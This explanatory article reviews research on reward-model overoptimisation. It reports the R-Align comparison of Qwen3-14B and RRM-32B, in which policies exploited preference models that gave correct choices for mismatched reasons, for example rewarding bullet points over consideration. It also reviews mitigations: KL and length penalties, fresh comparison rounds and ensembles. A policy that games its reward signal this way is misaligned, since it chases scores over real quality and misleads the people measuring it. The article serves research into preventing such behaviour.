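Generative preference models write out a judgement before choosing, so researchers can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two models were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%) and the human votes in PPE (65.2% and 65.1%).

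The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy using rewards from Qwen3-14B in one run and RRM-32B in the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general chat, science, coding and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

To investigate why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with a reference explanation. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The preference model correctly chooses a comforting reply over a clinical one, but gives the reply's bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points instead of becoming more considerate.

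On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was similar on RewardBench 2 (37% and 20%) and larger on PPE (62% and 37%).

Across the preference models that the researchers used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average quality of the resulting policies. The share of comparisons in which a preference model both chose correctly and gave a reason that matched the reference explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The sample was small and included several models the researchers trained themselves. Gemini wrote most of the reference explanations, so a low match may sometimes mean that a preference model gave a different but valid reason.

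A training experiment gives stronger evidence that reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained generative preference models in two ways, rewarding either every correct choice or only correct choices with matching reasons. They then used each preference model to train a policy and averaged that policy's results on eight tests.

| Preference model | No further training | Rewarded for correct choices | Rewarded for correct choices with matching reasons |
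|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before this training. Checking the reasons added about 2 points over checking only the choices. Rewarding correct choices alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%.

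The policies improved mostly in general chat. With the best preference model, the score on Arena-Hard rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while results on mathematics, science and coding stayed about the same or fell slightly.

### What reduces over-optimisation

A KL penalty limits over-optimisation mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the preference model's score at a given KL divergence but did not change true quality, so its effect on quality was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

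A length penalty targets one known flaw, but a policy can still exploit others. In the DPO experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. The correction did not stop the win rate from falling with further optimisation, and may have made the fall worse.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses addresses the cause more directly. Crowdworkers clearly preferred an assistant that Bai and colleagues updated weekly with such comparisons to one trained only on the earlier data. The updated assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, but the researchers report that experiments with these held equal support their conclusion that the updates helped.

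Each new round of comparisons was harder to judge, so the preference model had to learn finer distinctions. The final model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the early assistant, 70% from best-of-N and 67% from the latest policies.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of such rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new preference model for each, the gain in true quality increases by:

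β × d × log k

Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that new rounds do not reduce the loss from random error, which α reflects.

Developers can also combine several preference models in an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores or using the lowest one. This lowers the score of a response that only one model overrates. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, one of which concluded that they do not eliminate it. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because several models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's responses nearly the same score. But an ensemble can't correct errors that all its models learned from the same labellers.
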